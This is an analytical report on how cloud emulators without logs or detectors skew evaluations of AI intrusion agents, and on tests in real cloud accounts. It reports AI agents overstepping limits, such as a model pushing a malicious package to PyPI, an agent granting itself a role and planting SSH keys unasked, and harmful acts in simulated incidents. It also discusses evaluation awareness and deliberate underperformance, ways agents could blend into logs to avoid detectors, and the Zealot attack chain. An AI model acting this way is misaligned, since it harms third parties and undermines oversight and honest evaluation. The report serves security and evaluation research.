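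LocalStack's activity-log records arrive sooner than Azure's but are easier to lose. They arrive within seconds, whereas Azure can take up to 90 minutes after a customer creates a diagnostic setting. By default, LocalStack keeps 10,000 events per subscription and discards the oldest once it reaches the limit, so a very busy agent could push its own early calls out of the log. LocalStack also loses the whole log when it stops, so testers need to export it first.

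LocalStack for Azure stores alert rules but never evaluates them, so no alert fires. The activity log's Security category stays empty, and LocalStack doesn't emulate Microsoft Sentinel, which security teams use to analyse logs from many sources. According to an April 2026 version of LocalStack's *Log Analytics*, the emulator didn't support Microsoft Defender or KQL queries either. LocalStack has since added KQL queries.

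Emulators of Google Cloud lag further behind. Google provides official emulators for Pub/Sub, Spanner, Bigtable, Datastore and Firestore, according to ADMIN Magazine. Pub/Sub passes messages between programs and the others are databases, so the list includes neither an audit log nor a detector.

Independent emulators cover more of Google Cloud, but not its audit and detection functions. Floci's *GCP on localhost:4588* advertises 29 services, and its *Services Overview* lists Cloud Logging but not Security Command Center. Floci's *Cloud Logging* describes the emulator's main use as checking what an application wrote to its own log. The emulator doesn't support protoPayload, the field that holds the contents of a Google audit record. If an agent reads a secret, an application might log it, but Floci documents no automatic audit entry like Google's.

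By default, Floci's Google emulator also accepts requests without credentials. An audit entry for such a request would have no principal to record. Blackwell Systems' *Building a GCP Secret Manager Emulator for Offline Integration Testing* describes a narrower tool, which covers only Google's service for storing secrets and deliberately omits identity and permission checks. It calls the tool "a development tool", not a security emulator. The security section of localgcloud's *Services Overview*, which covers another Google emulator, lists only Secret Manager.

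| Emulator | Audit records | Alerts based on activity |
|---|---|---|
| LocalStack for AWS | Yes, with file writes as the documented example | None documented for CloudTrail |
| Floci for AWS | Some S3 operations and two changes to secrets | None |
| CloudMock | A partial log in memory | No Insights events |
| Noctaxris | Calls recorded as they happen | None, though users can insert findings |
| LocalStack for Azure | Writes, deletions and actions, plus many resource logs | None, because it never evaluates alert rules |
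| Floci for Google Cloud | None documented, only what applications write themselves | No Security Command Center |

### Why judgement is hard to copy

Developers could copy some fixed rules fairly easily. For example, an emulator that handles DeleteTrail could raise GuardDuty's finding for a deleted trail. Testers can also run published detection rules over the calls that an emulator records, but this would only show whether the calls match those rules. Nobody outside AWS can reproduce GuardDuty's proprietary correlation exactly.

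Threat intelligence is harder to copy because the lists change and much of their value comes from the large number of customers AWS serves. AWS can learn from an attack on one customer and protect the rest, while an emulator's developers have no comparable source. Even a copy of the lists would be of little use in a sealed test, because the agent calls the emulator from the same machine or a private network, so its address has no reputation to check.

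The emulators also lack the network signals that GuardDuty reads, for a similar reason. Noctaxris can produce flow logs only from lines that the user supplies, because it has no real virtual network to observe. According to LocalStack's documentation for Azure, no traffic passes through its emulated network security groups. Even an exact copy of GuardDuty's software would therefore have only part of its usual input.

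The lack of account history may be the biggest obstacle to emulating threat detection. WireMock's *Amazon GuardDuty*, a template for imitating the service's API, gives the example of GuardDuty detecting virtual machines launched in a region that the customer has never used. A newly started emulator has no history of use in any region. A detector that flagged every first use would flag the tester's own setup as well as the agent, and one that waited for a baseline would probably flag nothing before the test ended.

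Developers could fill the gap with months of artificial activity, but the baseline would then depend on their guesses about what a normal company does. Keeping that history would also conflict with how people use emulators. Blackwell Systems advises restarting its emulator between test runs so that each begins from a clean state. This makes software tests repeatable, but it erases the activity history an anomaly detector needs.

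### What sample alerts are good for

Providers offer a simple way to get an alert without an intrusion. AWS's *Generating sample findings in GuardDuty* explains that a customer can request one sample of every supported finding type, including attack sequences, or use the CreateSampleFindings operation to choose particular types. GuardDuty fills the samples with placeholder values. Their titles start with "[SAMPLE]" in the console, and a field in the underlying data also marks them as samples.

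A security team can use sample findings to see what information a finding contains, test whether a filter hides the right types and confirm that a critical finding reaches the person on call. Samples are less useful for practising a full response. AWS's *Testing and evaluating GuardDuty detections* notes that they aren't tied to actual resources in the account, so there is no compromised machine to isolate or stolen key to disable.

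Sample findings can't measure an agent, because the tester's request creates them. The account would contain the same samples whether the agent was careful, reckless or absent. Counting them would add the same number of false detections to every run, so a scoring script should exclude anything marked as a sample. This also applies to emulators. CreateSampleFindings is one of the 85 operations that winterbaume supports, but an emulator can support it without being able to detect anything. Findings inserted into Noctaxris may look more convincing, since the user can fill in details from the exercise, but they are no better as evidence of stealth.

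AWS also offers the GuardDuty Tester, which produces real findings. It sets up machines, buckets and other resources, then runs scripts that perform suspicious actions on them. One script, for example, makes a virtual machine look up a domain associated with Bitcoin mining. GuardDuty detects the activity in the usual way, so the finding refers to an existing resource that a team can investigate. AWS says the tool covers more than 100 combinations of finding type and resource. AWS's *Test GuardDuty findings in dedicated accounts* recommends running it in an isolated account.

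Researchers could run a few of these scripts before testing an agent to confirm that GuardDuty is working and that its alerts arrive. If the scripts raise alerts and the agent doesn't, broken notifications are a less likely explanation for the agent's lack of alerts. But the GuardDuty Tester covers only findings based on fixed rules and threat intelligence. AWS leaves out anomaly-based findings because they need a baseline. Apart from any threat intelligence matches, six of build-bot's ten calls in the earlier example could have triggered only anomaly-based findings, so a successful run of the tool would not show that GuardDuty was ready to flag those calls.

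## How does missing telemetry distort the results of an intrusion test?

Claude Mythos Preview took over the whole of The Last Ones, a range with no active defenders, in 3 of 10 attempts. In its April 2026 report, AISI concluded that the model could attack at least small, weakly defended company networks on its own once it had access, but left open how it would fare against well-defended ones. The test recorded nothing that would show whether a security team would have missed all three takeovers or stopped each of them within the first hour.

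Mock clouds without detection leave the same gap. Their success rates can be accurate for an undefended account, but readers have to guess how an agent would fare in a monitored one, and that guess can be too high or too low.

### What a success rate leaves open

Undetected success can be written as a probability:

P(goal reached and no timely alert)

An alert is timely if, before the agent reaches the goal, it reaches a defender who would act on it. Suppose S is the share of runs in which the agent reaches the goal, and F is the share of those successful runs that produce a timely alert. The rate of undetected success is S × (1 − F). A test without telemetry measures S but not F, so undetected success could be anywhere from zero to S. For Mythos Preview on The Last Ones, that range is zero to 30%.

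More attempts would not close this gap. With 3 successes in 10 attempts, a standard 95% confidence interval for the success rate spans about 11% to 60%. A thousand attempts would narrow that interval considerably, but without the missing telemetry, the rate of undetected success could still be anywhere from zero to the full success rate.

Researchers might hope that the success rate at least puts agents in the right order. It may not, as two invented agents show.

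| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs that reach the goal | 80% | 50% |
| Successful runs with a timely alert | 90% | 40% |
| Undetected success | 80% × 10% = 8% | 50% × 60% = 30% |

A test without alerts would rank A first by a wide margin, but in a monitored account, B is almost four times as likely as A to reach the goal unnoticed. If B's figures stay the same, A's higher success rate keeps it ahead as long as timely alerts follow fewer than 62.5% of its successes. A tester with no alert data can't tell whether A's alert rate is below that threshold.

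Missing telemetry also distorts comparisons over time. A month after its first report, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, double the earlier success rate, according to Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. If timely alerts would have followed half of the older version's successes and three quarters of the newer one's, the rate of undetected success would have stayed at 15%. If they would have followed fewer than half of the newer version's successes, that rate would have more than doubled.

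Even when a test collects alerts, the totals may give only a range for how often the agent succeeds undetected, unless testers match each alert to a run. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of runs, and 60% of all runs produce a timely alert. If every alert falls on a successful run, the agent succeeds undetected in 20% of runs. If all the failed runs produce alerts, it succeeds undetected in 40%.

### How small risks add up

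Noise matters because every extra call could raise an alert. If each call has the same chance p of raising one, whatever happened before, then n calls all pass unnoticed with probability (1 − p)^n, and the chance of at least one alert is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If p, the chance that a single call raises an alert, is 0.5%, an agent that reaches its goal in 56 calls has about a 24% chance of raising at least one alert, and an agent that takes 400 calls has about an 87% chance. An alert becomes more likely than not after 139 calls. To keep the risk below 10%, an agent would have to finish within 21 calls.

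Agents do differ this much in how many tool calls they make. *Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) tested a range of models on Cybench, a set of 39 capture-the-flag challenges. DeepSeek v4 Flash solved 86% of them and averaged 145 tool calls, while Claude Opus 4.8 solved 76% and averaged 24. If every tool call carried a 0.5% risk of an alert, DeepSeek v4 Flash would have about a 52% chance of raising one, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 11%. DeepSeek v4 Flash would then succeed undetected roughly 42% of the time and Claude Opus 4.8 roughly 68%, so DeepSeek's lead of ten percentage points would become a deficit of 26.

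The calculation shows that a difference in activity of this size could easily outweigh the difference in success. It doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.8 is stealthier, because the 0.5% is invented and some of these tool calls would have run code on the agent's own machine, where no defender could see them.

Real alerts aren't independent, so the formula is better for showing how risk grows than for predicting an alert rate. Calls also carry different risks. DeleteTrail matches a fixed rule every time, while listing storage buckets carries little risk for an identity that does it all day. The formula can easily account for this difference by using a separate p for each call and multiplying the chances of going unnoticed.

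A bigger difficulty is that a single cause can determine whether many calls raise an alert. If the agent's address is on a threat list, its first call may raise an alert, but if it isn't, none of the agent's 400 calls will raise that alert. Or suppose half of all accounts have a detector that flags 1% of the agent's calls, and the other half have no detector. The average chance of an alert is still 0.5% per call, but the chance of at least one alert over 400 calls is about 49% instead of 87%, because calls in the accounts without a detector never raise an alert.

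Thresholds can make the risk of an alert jump suddenly. A rule that fires on the fortieth refused call in an hour raises no alert for the first 39, then always raises one on the next. Rules that correlate events have a similar effect, since a call that means little by itself may complete a suspicious sequence if it follows a change of permissions. Researchers therefore can't estimate how many alerts an agent would trigger by multiplying its number of calls by the alert rate of an agent that behaves differently.

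### When an alert comes too late

An alert stops an attack only if its delay plus the defender's response time is shorter than the time the agent still needs to reach the goal, counting from the call that triggered the alert.

Suppose a detection service flags a call that an agent makes in minute 2. The alert takes five minutes to arrive, and the security team takes another 25 to investigate and disable the stolen key. The agent loses access in minute 32.

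| Agent reaches the goal in | Has the alert arrived? | Has the team disabled the key? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 5 | No | No | Undetected success |
| Minute 20 | Yes | No | Success, detected but not stopped |
| Minute 60, if nobody interferes | Yes | Yes | Failure |

On a mock cloud without detection, all three runs would count as successes.

A security team that responds fast enough to stop a human intruder may be too slow to stop an AI agent. An agent that needs five minutes doesn't have to hide from a team that needs half an hour. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation RAND found that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved each of their capture-the-flag challenges in under an hour. In an earlier study, people had struggled with the harder ones for up to eight hours, even with a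 chatbot to help.

Acting quickly also makes alerts more likely, because a burst of calls can cross a threshold that the same calls would stay under if spread out. Forty attempts to assume a role look much less unusual over a month than in ten minutes. But a slower pace gives the defender more time to notice something else. Which pace works better depends on the detector and the people who read its alerts, and a mock cloud usually has neither.

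Mock clouds can also distort how long an agent takes to reach its goal. The agent may finish sooner than it would in a real account because it doesn't face a real provider's delays and rate limits, or later if it has to work around operations that the emulator doesn't support.

The value of a late alert depends on the agent's goal. A team that responds an hour late can still prevent most of the damage if the agent is trying to mine cryptocurrency or keep access for months, but it cannot retrieve a payroll file that the agent has already copied.

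### The same network with and without a defender

Running the same attack with and without a defender is the best way to see how a missing defender changes the result. Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues did this in *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), using two simulated company networks and an attacking agent based on Claude Opus 4.6. In some runs, they added a defending AI agent with a 30-minute head start, administrator passwords and access to the monitoring tools. The networks were not cloud accounts, but they had working logs and alerts.

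An attacker using Opus 4.6 eventually took over every machine in a network that modelled a healthcare provider and a government agency when there was no defender, but took over none when a defender used the same model. The monitoring system produced 4,157 alerts, and the defender detected the attack after 32 minutes and had contained it by minute 48. The attacker tried to get around the blocks for the next six hours but failed.

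Detection alone may not explain this large difference, because the defender had also removed old malware and added firewall rules before the attack began. The runs also differed in length. Without a defender, the attacker needed about 48 hours over several sessions, and it captured only three machines in its first session, which lasted just over four hours. The researchers ended the defended run after less than seven hours. A smaller defending model also kept the attacker out of every machine, even though it put its firewall rules in the wrong place and monitored the wrong part of the network. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues attribute that result mainly to strong passwords and other protections already in place.

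In the other network, which modelled a technology company, the defender that detected the attack sooner slowed it less. Without a defender, the attacker took over 11 machines in 4 hours 11 minutes. The Opus 4.6 defender took about two hours to detect the attack, but it also changed passwords across the company. The attacker still won, but it needed 12 hours 9 minutes and took over only six machines. The smaller defender detected the attack after about 20 minutes, but it changed none of those passwords and later locked itself out of its own machine. The attacker again took over 11 machines, this time in 4 hours 45 minutes.

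Each setting had only one or two runs, so the exact figures could easily differ if the test were repeated. Still, the smaller model noticed the attack much sooner but achieved almost nothing as a defender, because it didn't respond effectively. A test that records time to detection but has no defender would have rated its network as the better protected of the two.

Researchers also need to decide what counts as detection. *Synthetic APTs* (2026), another test with AI attackers and defenders, measures the time from the attacker's first observable action to the defender's first detection event, which can be an alert, a log entry or a response. In a cloud account, a log entry would be far too weak a criterion, because CloudTrail records most control-plane calls whether or not anyone finds them suspicious. If log entries counted, an agent would be detected almost at once in nearly every run.

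### Errors in both directions

Tests without telemetry overrate noisy agents because nobody cuts them off partway through. The agents also keep all the access they gain, since no defender revokes a key or changes a password during the test.

Large token budgets add to this advantage. AISI let Mythos Preview use up to 100 million tokens per attempt on its ranges, and the model's performance was still improving at that limit. An agent that uses more tokens usually takes more actions, which creates more chances of an alert. A defender would therefore be most likely to prevent the steps that come late in a long run. In a defended range, progress would probably have levelled off at a lower token count.

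Resetting the target between attempts has a similar effect. An agent that succeeds in 30% of independent attempts has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten. But if a failed attempt on a real company raises an alert, the security team may disable the stolen key and fix the weakness the agent was using, which would make a second attempt harder or prevent it. The 97% estimate would fit an intruder who tries ten unconnected companies better than one who tries the same company ten times.

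Other errors make agents look less stealthy than they are. A capable agent might study what build-bot normally does, try only one role and wait for the nightly upload so that its calls blend in. On a mock cloud, it gains nothing from this care, which may even lower its score if the test caps time or tokens. The agent may therefore make much more noise in the test than it would if alerts mattered.

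Telling the agent to avoid detection solves only part of this problem. The agent may slow down or make fewer calls, and researchers can observe that it tried to evade detection, but without a detector neither they nor the agent can tell whether it succeeded.

The emulator can also create noise. When an agent calls an operation that the emulator doesn't support, it gets an error and may try again with different parameters, in another region or through another tool. In a real account, the first call might have worked. Suppose an agent needs 56 calls to reach its goal and makes another 40 because of errors like this. At a risk of 0.5% per call, the extra calls raise its estimated chance of triggering an alert from 24% to 38%.

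An emulator that is too permissive can make an agent look quieter than it is if researchers measure noise by refusals. Floci's emulator for Google Cloud, for example, accepts requests without credentials by default, so an agent that would be refused repeatedly in a real project gets none of those refusals.

The size of these errors depends on the agent, so they don't cancel out predictably. An agent that works by trial and error gains most from the absence of a defender, and it is also the most likely to run into the emulator's gaps. Researchers therefore can't correct the results by subtracting a fixed margin from every agent's score.

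### Could a missing detector reveal the test?

So far the agent has behaved the same way whether or not it was monitored. But a model may recognise that it is in a test, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently.

AI models can distinguish tests from real use fairly well when asked. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models to tell them apart. They scored each model by AUROC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real interaction. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing, and the newest model did best in each of the three closed-source families.

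When shown transcripts from Cybench, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "test" about 60% of the time with one wording of the question and at least 95% of the time with another. Li and colleagues measured whether models can recognise a test when asked, and they leave open whether models do so unprompted or act on it.

A model's unprompted remarks are a poor guide to whether it recognises a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an AISI comparison of two Claude models. When asked afterwards, Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, and the older Opus 4.5 only 12.5%. But Opus 4.6 mentioned unprompted that it might be in a test in just 2.3% of cases, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5. Researchers who search an agent's reasoning for such remarks could therefore conclude that the newer model was less aware of being tested, when it was better at recognising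 tests.

Evidence is mixed on how recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered the internal workings of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to suppress its remarks about being in a test. The model became more likely to misbehave in some scenarios designed to tempt it, which suggests that awareness of the test had been restraining it. For open-weight reasoning models, *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* cites work in which adding or removing such remarks had at most small effects on the answers. Li and colleagues add that a model may behave worse in a test because it infers that its actions have no real consequences.

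The last possibility is the most relevant to intrusion tests. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its models gained access to real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The instructions said that the models had no internet access, but a configuration error left them connected. In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software, and 15 outside systems installed it. The model kept describing the internet as a simulation. When Anthropic showed the same evidence to other copies of Mythos 5 one piece at a time, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, whereas the model had clearly recognised about 1% as real during the incident.

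Anthropic then replayed parts of the incident with edited evidence. When the model was about to commit to the upload, clearer signs of a real system led it to write that the target might be real in about 88% of replays, up from about 11%. But it went ahead with the upload in about 45% of replays with or without those signs. Only an explicit statement that the host was on the public internet and was not an emulated service stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, in 22% of replays it looked for a simulated place to upload the package instead.

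Claude Opus 4.7's behaviour depended more on permission than on evidence that its target was real. The model recognised that the target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. In Anthropic's replays, it interacted with the company's system about 69% of the time. Adding a domain record that showed a long-established business made almost no difference, but a banner stating that access wasn't permitted cut the rate to about 23%, and an explicit instruction cut it to zero.

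These results suggest that small changes in realism may affect an agent's behaviour less than researchers might fear. They also show that a model's stated belief about its surroundings is weak evidence of why it acted. Neither finding is about whether agents try to hide their activity. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal anything in the four incidents, but the models mostly described their targets as part of an exercise, so they may have seen no reason to hide.

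Anthropic also built simulated versions of the incidents, in which the only solution to the task lay outside the permitted targets. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of 150 runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in 31% and 33%. In all of these harmful runs, the model described the setting as fake in some way. If agents are also less careful when they think a cloud is fake, a mock cloud would overstate how reckless and noisy they are in real accounts. But Anthropic notes that the settings really were fake, so the models were right and the results may not carry over to real systems.

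In one of the incidents, an unreleased Anthropic model spent a long time trying to work out whether the internet it had reached was real. It treated two clues as evidence of a simulation: a well-known public storage bucket was missing, and some replies came back too quickly. One error arrived in 0.155 seconds, which the model considered far too fast for the route the request had to take. The internet was real, but the same clues would have supported the right conclusion on a mock cloud. A local emulator would not be expected to contain other companies' public buckets, and it can reply without sending anything across a network.

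Missing telemetry might also be a clue that the agent is in an emulator. Finding GuardDuty turned off would reveal little, because it is off by default in real accounts. A missing event history would be much stranger, because every AWS account has one. If an agent with permission to read that history makes several changes, waits 15 minutes and finds no trace of them, it has good reason to suspect an emulator.

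It is still uncertain whether agents notice missing telemetry, or change their behaviour if they do. Anthropic varied certificates, company names and statements about the network, and Li and colleagues used records of chats and coding sessions. Neither study varied whether cloud logs and alerts were present. A direct test would give the same agent the same task in two accounts that differ only in whether they have visible logs and detectors, and compare the calls it makes.

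### What undefended tests can still measure

Supporters of undefended tests can reply that such tests measure an upper limit, since an agent can't succeed undetected more often than it succeeds at all. If a model never gets past the third step of an undefended range, it would presumably do worse against a competent security team, and the developer has learned something useful at low cost. Many real systems also have weak defences, and an undefended test may closely resemble an attack on one of them, which is how AISI presented its result for Mythos Preview. Kassianik and colleagues likewise call measurements of peak capability useful but incomplete.

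A success rate sets an upper limit on the rate of undetected success, and this limit is most informative when it is low. A success rate of 5% means that at most 5% of attempts succeeded undetected, whereas with a rate of 95% the undetected share could be anywhere from 0% to 95%. As agents improve, success rates alone therefore become less useful for predicting how they would fare against a defender.

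AISI warned in April that undefended ranges would soon stop separating the most capable models, and this has already happened to The Last Ones. By the time of AISI's later tests, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 could nearly complete it, according to The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance*. AISI has since built harder ranges. Its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, describes a range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every completed run, and GPT-5.6 Sol never did.

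Zero Energy shows differences between models that look similar on The Last Ones. But a more secure network isn't necessarily better monitored. A strong password can stop an agent without anyone noticing the attempt, and an agent that gets past every control may leave hundreds of alerts behind. If a model always succeeds, its rate of undetected success could be anywhere from zero to 100%, and researchers can't narrow that range unless they also record when a defender would have noticed.

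The upper limit also holds only for the environment where researchers measured it. An agent may do worse on an emulator than in a real account because the emulator lacks an operation that the attack needs, or because the agent recognises the test and deliberately underperforms. In either case, the success rate on the emulator isn't an upper limit for the real account.

Logs can even help an intruder. In the technology company's network, the Opus 4.6 defender had changed the passwords but left the monitoring system's default login in place. The attacker used that login to read the logs, found the commands the defender had used to set the new passwords, and used one of those passwords to take control of the company's Windows accounts. In an AWS account, an agent that can read the audit log could learn which roles build-bot normally uses and when. A mock cloud without logs removes both that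 opportunity and the risk of detection.

Sperisen and colleagues recommend tests with active defenders who can detect and counter an attack, but warn that these tests are much more complex and expensive to build, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. They also point out that AI may be making defenders better, which tests of offence alone don't measure. An agent's rate of undetected success therefore depends on the detector and team it was tested against, and can change when either improves, even if the agent stays the same.

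## What have tests of AI agents in real cloud accounts shown about detection?

At least three organisations, AISI and two security companies, have let AI agents attack real cloud accounts and published information about the alerts. Each reports that a detector picked up at least some of the agents' activity, though AISI also reports that a second detector flagged nothing. Only one organisation gives a detection rate, and it sells the detector.

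### AISI's attack on its own platform

AISI spent two weeks using a range of frontier models to look for misconfigurations in its research platform, which runs on AWS. The agents worked in the platform's staging copy, which has the same defences as the live platform but contained no real data. The exercise could not disrupt the live platform's users. AISI did not list measuring detection among its aims, which may be why it wrote only one paragraph about alerts.

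AISI assumed that the attacker had already broken in and had a command line on a developer's virtual machine, with the access of an ordinary researcher. The attacker's goals were to gain wider permissions, reach other researchers' data or steal credentials. Starting on a machine inside the platform removes some chances of detection, because the agent doesn't need to steal a first login or connect from a suspicious address.

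The teams tried three methods. In the first, a commercial coding agent reviewed the platform's private source code. This produced the most reports of "high" or "critical" weaknesses, but an experienced engineer found that many were less serious than reported or impossible to exploit. Some were deliberate design choices, and some were already handled elsewhere in the code. This method was the easiest to start, but it took the most time for AISI's staff because the reports had to be checked.

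The second method was closest to an intrusion test. AISI built an autonomous agent with Inspect, its open-source testing framework, and told the agent to reach information that a researcher should not be able to read. In the third method, a security researcher steered a coding agent, approved each action before it ran and followed up the best leads by hand.

The second and third methods both found the same flaw in the platform's isolation. An ordinary user could chain five independent steps to get into other users' workloads and data without the victims doing anything. AISI's engineers could follow the path but found it unintuitive, and thought a routine review would probably have missed it. One model found the attack for under £150 in tokens. AISI has since fixed the flaw. AISI describes what the attack achieved but not the five steps, so outsiders can't work out which of them a detector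 should have caught.

A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the autonomous agent's activity. A more advanced system, which scans the cloud environment from outside and has a small sensor on each host, flagged some of the agent's aggressive behaviour, such as repeated attempts to assume credentials. It also flagged unexpected traffic from the staging environment.

AISI doesn't name either product or say what data the basic one reads. The basic system may never have received records of the agent's activity, which a customer could fix by connecting another log. Or it may have received the records and failed to flag them, which would take better rules or a different product to fix.

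AISI also leaves out most of what a reader would need to estimate how often the agent succeeded undetected. It doesn't report the number or timing of alerts, how often the agent succeeded or how the models compared. Its description fits at least two possibilities. The run that found the five-step attack may have raised no alert, and the repeated attempts to assume credentials may have come from runs that failed. Or the advanced system may have flagged the successful run at the first step, early enough for a defender to stop it.

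The detection result covers only the autonomous agent. AISI doesn't report whether either system flagged the agent steered by a researcher, although both methods found the same flaw. A comparison could have shown whether human approval of each action makes an intrusion harder to detect.

The staging copy mirrored the live platform's defences, but it presumably had fewer users and less traffic, so some of the activity that stood out there might blend in on the live platform. This probably matters less for the repeated attempts to assume credentials, which would look odd in most accounts.

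### Zealot in Google Cloud

Unit 42, Palo Alto Networks' research team, built Zealot to find out whether AI could carry out a whole cloud attack by itself. Zealot is a team of agents in which a supervisor plans the attack and instructs three specialists, one each for networks, web applications and cloud services. Only the supervisor sees everything the team has found. Unit 42 chose this design partly because agents without a supervisor repeated or contradicted one another's actions, which would probably also have created noise in a monitored account. Unit 42 doesn't name the models it used.

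Unit 42 planted vulnerabilities in the target, an isolated Google Cloud environment. Zealot started on a virtual machine there, with a short prompt to steal sensitive data from BigQuery, Google's data warehouse.

The network specialist found a connected network with a machine running a web application. The application had a server-side request forgery flaw, which lets an outsider make a web server send requests for them. Zealot used this flaw to query the metadata service, an internal address from which a virtual machine gets its credentials, and received an access token for the machine's service account.

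With this token, the cloud specialist listed the account's permissions and the BigQuery datasets. It picked a dataset with "production" in its label, but Google refused it access. The agent then created a storage bucket and exported the table into it. It couldn't read the bucket either, so it granted itself a role with read access and took the data.

Unit 42's article ends by listing eight types of alert that its company's Cortex products have for Zealot's behaviour. It doesn't match them to the stages of the attack, so the table below does, based on the alerts' names.

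| Stage | What Zealot did | Alert types that seem to fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Scanned the networks and found the web application | Enumeration of cloud infrastructure |
| First access | Took a token from the metadata service | Unusual access to the metadata service |
| Exploration | Listed permissions and datasets with the stolen token | Unusual enumeration of permissions by a non-human identity; a sequence of such enumeration; attempted impersonation of a service account; enumeration of storage |
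| Theft | Exported the table, gave itself a role and took the data | Transfer of BigQuery data to an outside project; copying of a stored file to an outside account |

Six of the eight alert types concern steps that come before the theft, so a defender might have had time to act. But Unit 42 doesn't say when any alert arrived, how often each type fired, how severe the alerts were or how many false alarms to expect. The false-alarm rate matters because an administrator who takes over an unfamiliar project also lists permissions and storage. A detector that flagged everyone who did this would catch Zealot, but its users would soon ignore it. Palo Alto Networks sells Cortex, so it has an interest in presenting the list as proof of good coverage.

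The list also has gaps. None of the eight alert names refers to an identity granting itself a role, although this step made the theft possible and Google always logs permission changes. In one case Zealot also planted SSH keys, which allow a later login, on a machine it had compromised, without being told to. None of the alert names refers to this either.

The enumeration alerts may also depend on Google's Data Access logs, which are mostly off by default. Unit 42 doesn't say which logs were on, or whether Google's own Security Command Center flagged anything.

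Unit 42 also warns that detection models built around human attackers are poor at catching agents, because agents move faster and leave different traces. SecurityWeek's *AI Can Autonomously Hack Cloud Systems With Minimal Oversight* repeats the warning. It is plausible, but it fits awkwardly with the list of eight alerts, and Unit 42 doesn't support it with a comparison, which would require having people carry out the same attack in the same environment and counting the alerts for both.

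Zealot wasn't fully autonomous. Its network specialist often fixed on an IP address and examined it exhaustively, even when a human could see at once that it was irrelevant. People sometimes had to step in to stop it. Without their help, Zealot might have triggered more alerts or used up its resources before reaching the data.

### Decoys in an AWS account

The third test, which has the most runs, comes from Tracebit, a company that sells canaries. These are decoys, such as fake credentials, that nobody has a legitimate reason to use, so any use alerts the defender. *Context bombs* (Cox, 2026) reports that Tracebit pointed ten frontier models at a live AWS environment. Across 951 attack runs, the agents took 14 minutes on average to gain administrator permissions.

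Tracebit reports that in 95.9% of runs, a canary gave a warning before the attack succeeded, a median of eight minutes before the agent's first critical action. Tracebit later specified that this is a percentage of the runs in which the agent compromised the account.

This is close to the share of successful runs with a timely alert, which is missing from the other two tests. If a defender would have acted on every warning in time, at most 4.1% of the 951 runs, or about 39, were undetected successes, even if every run compromised the account.

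That condition is hard to meet. The team in the previous section's example needed half an hour to receive an alert and disable the stolen key, so with a typical warning of eight minutes, it would usually be too late. A system that disabled the key automatically would have a much better chance of acting in time.

The result also provides little evidence about services such as GuardDuty. A canary doesn't need a baseline or a judgement about which calls are unusual, so it works from its first day in a new account, but it raises an alert only if the agent interacts with the decoy. Tracebit tested the kind of product it sells, and a customer who put the decoys in less tempting places might catch fewer agents.

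An intruder could try to counter decoys by warning the agent about them, but Tracebit found that such a warning could sharply reduce full compromise. The agents may have become wary of real credentials as well as fake ones. If so, an intruder would have to accept a lower chance of success to make the agent stealthier.

Decoys can also affect the attack itself. In July 2026, Tracebit published a follow-up on "context bombs", short texts planted inside a canary that trigger the attacking model's safeguards. Tracebit reported that the share of runs in which Claude Opus 4.8 took full control of the account fell from 93% to zero. Context bombs might not affect a model without such safeguards. An agent's success rate in a test can therefore depend on the text it reads in the account, even if no defender responds to an alert.

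Some of the company's later results rest on small samples. For its October 2026 study of deception in AWS, Tracebit (2026) ran each model about ten times per scenario. Even if a decoy caught a model in all ten runs, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would extend down to about 72%. Tracebit also excluded runs in which the model refused or its provider blocked it, rather than counting them as successful defence. This makes the results more relevant to attackers who can get around refusals and blocks.

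### A government study without an intrusion

In *When AI Leaves the Lab*, a study by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, teams from nine government organisations met weekly for a month and used frontier models to scan public code. The Centre is a partnership between the UK government's science and technology department and the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). No agent attacked a cloud account, so the study has no detection result. AISI describes its own exercise as similar, but the two are less alike than that suggests.

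The teams found 407 weaknesses in code. The AI model tokens cost £13,000, or about £32 per weakness. One weakness meant that an outsider could post a specially written GitHub comment that made the project's automated build system run their commands, which might have exposed the system's access tokens. The departments fixed all the critical weaknesses and found no evidence that anyone had exploited any of the 407.

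The study is still relevant to stealth because an intruder can read public code without making any calls in the victim's account, so neither CloudTrail nor GuardDuty would have anything to record. An agent that has already learned from the code which role it needs could skip much of the exploration that would otherwise expose it. An agent that starts a test in an unfamiliar account without this preparation may therefore be easier to detect than a well-prepared intruder.

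### The National Cyber Security Centre's view

The NCSC, the UK's national cyber security authority, has repeatedly said that AI-run attacks are noticeable. *Frontier AI Cyber Capabilities*, a research summary, cites earlier NCSC guidance that current AI attack activity triggers noticeable alerts and that organisations with effective monitoring can detect it.

On 24 November 2026, the agency published a post about attackers who use agent software designed for authorised security testing. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the agency considers this activity noisy and easy to detect, but warns that this "may not always be the case if future frameworks prioritise stealth".

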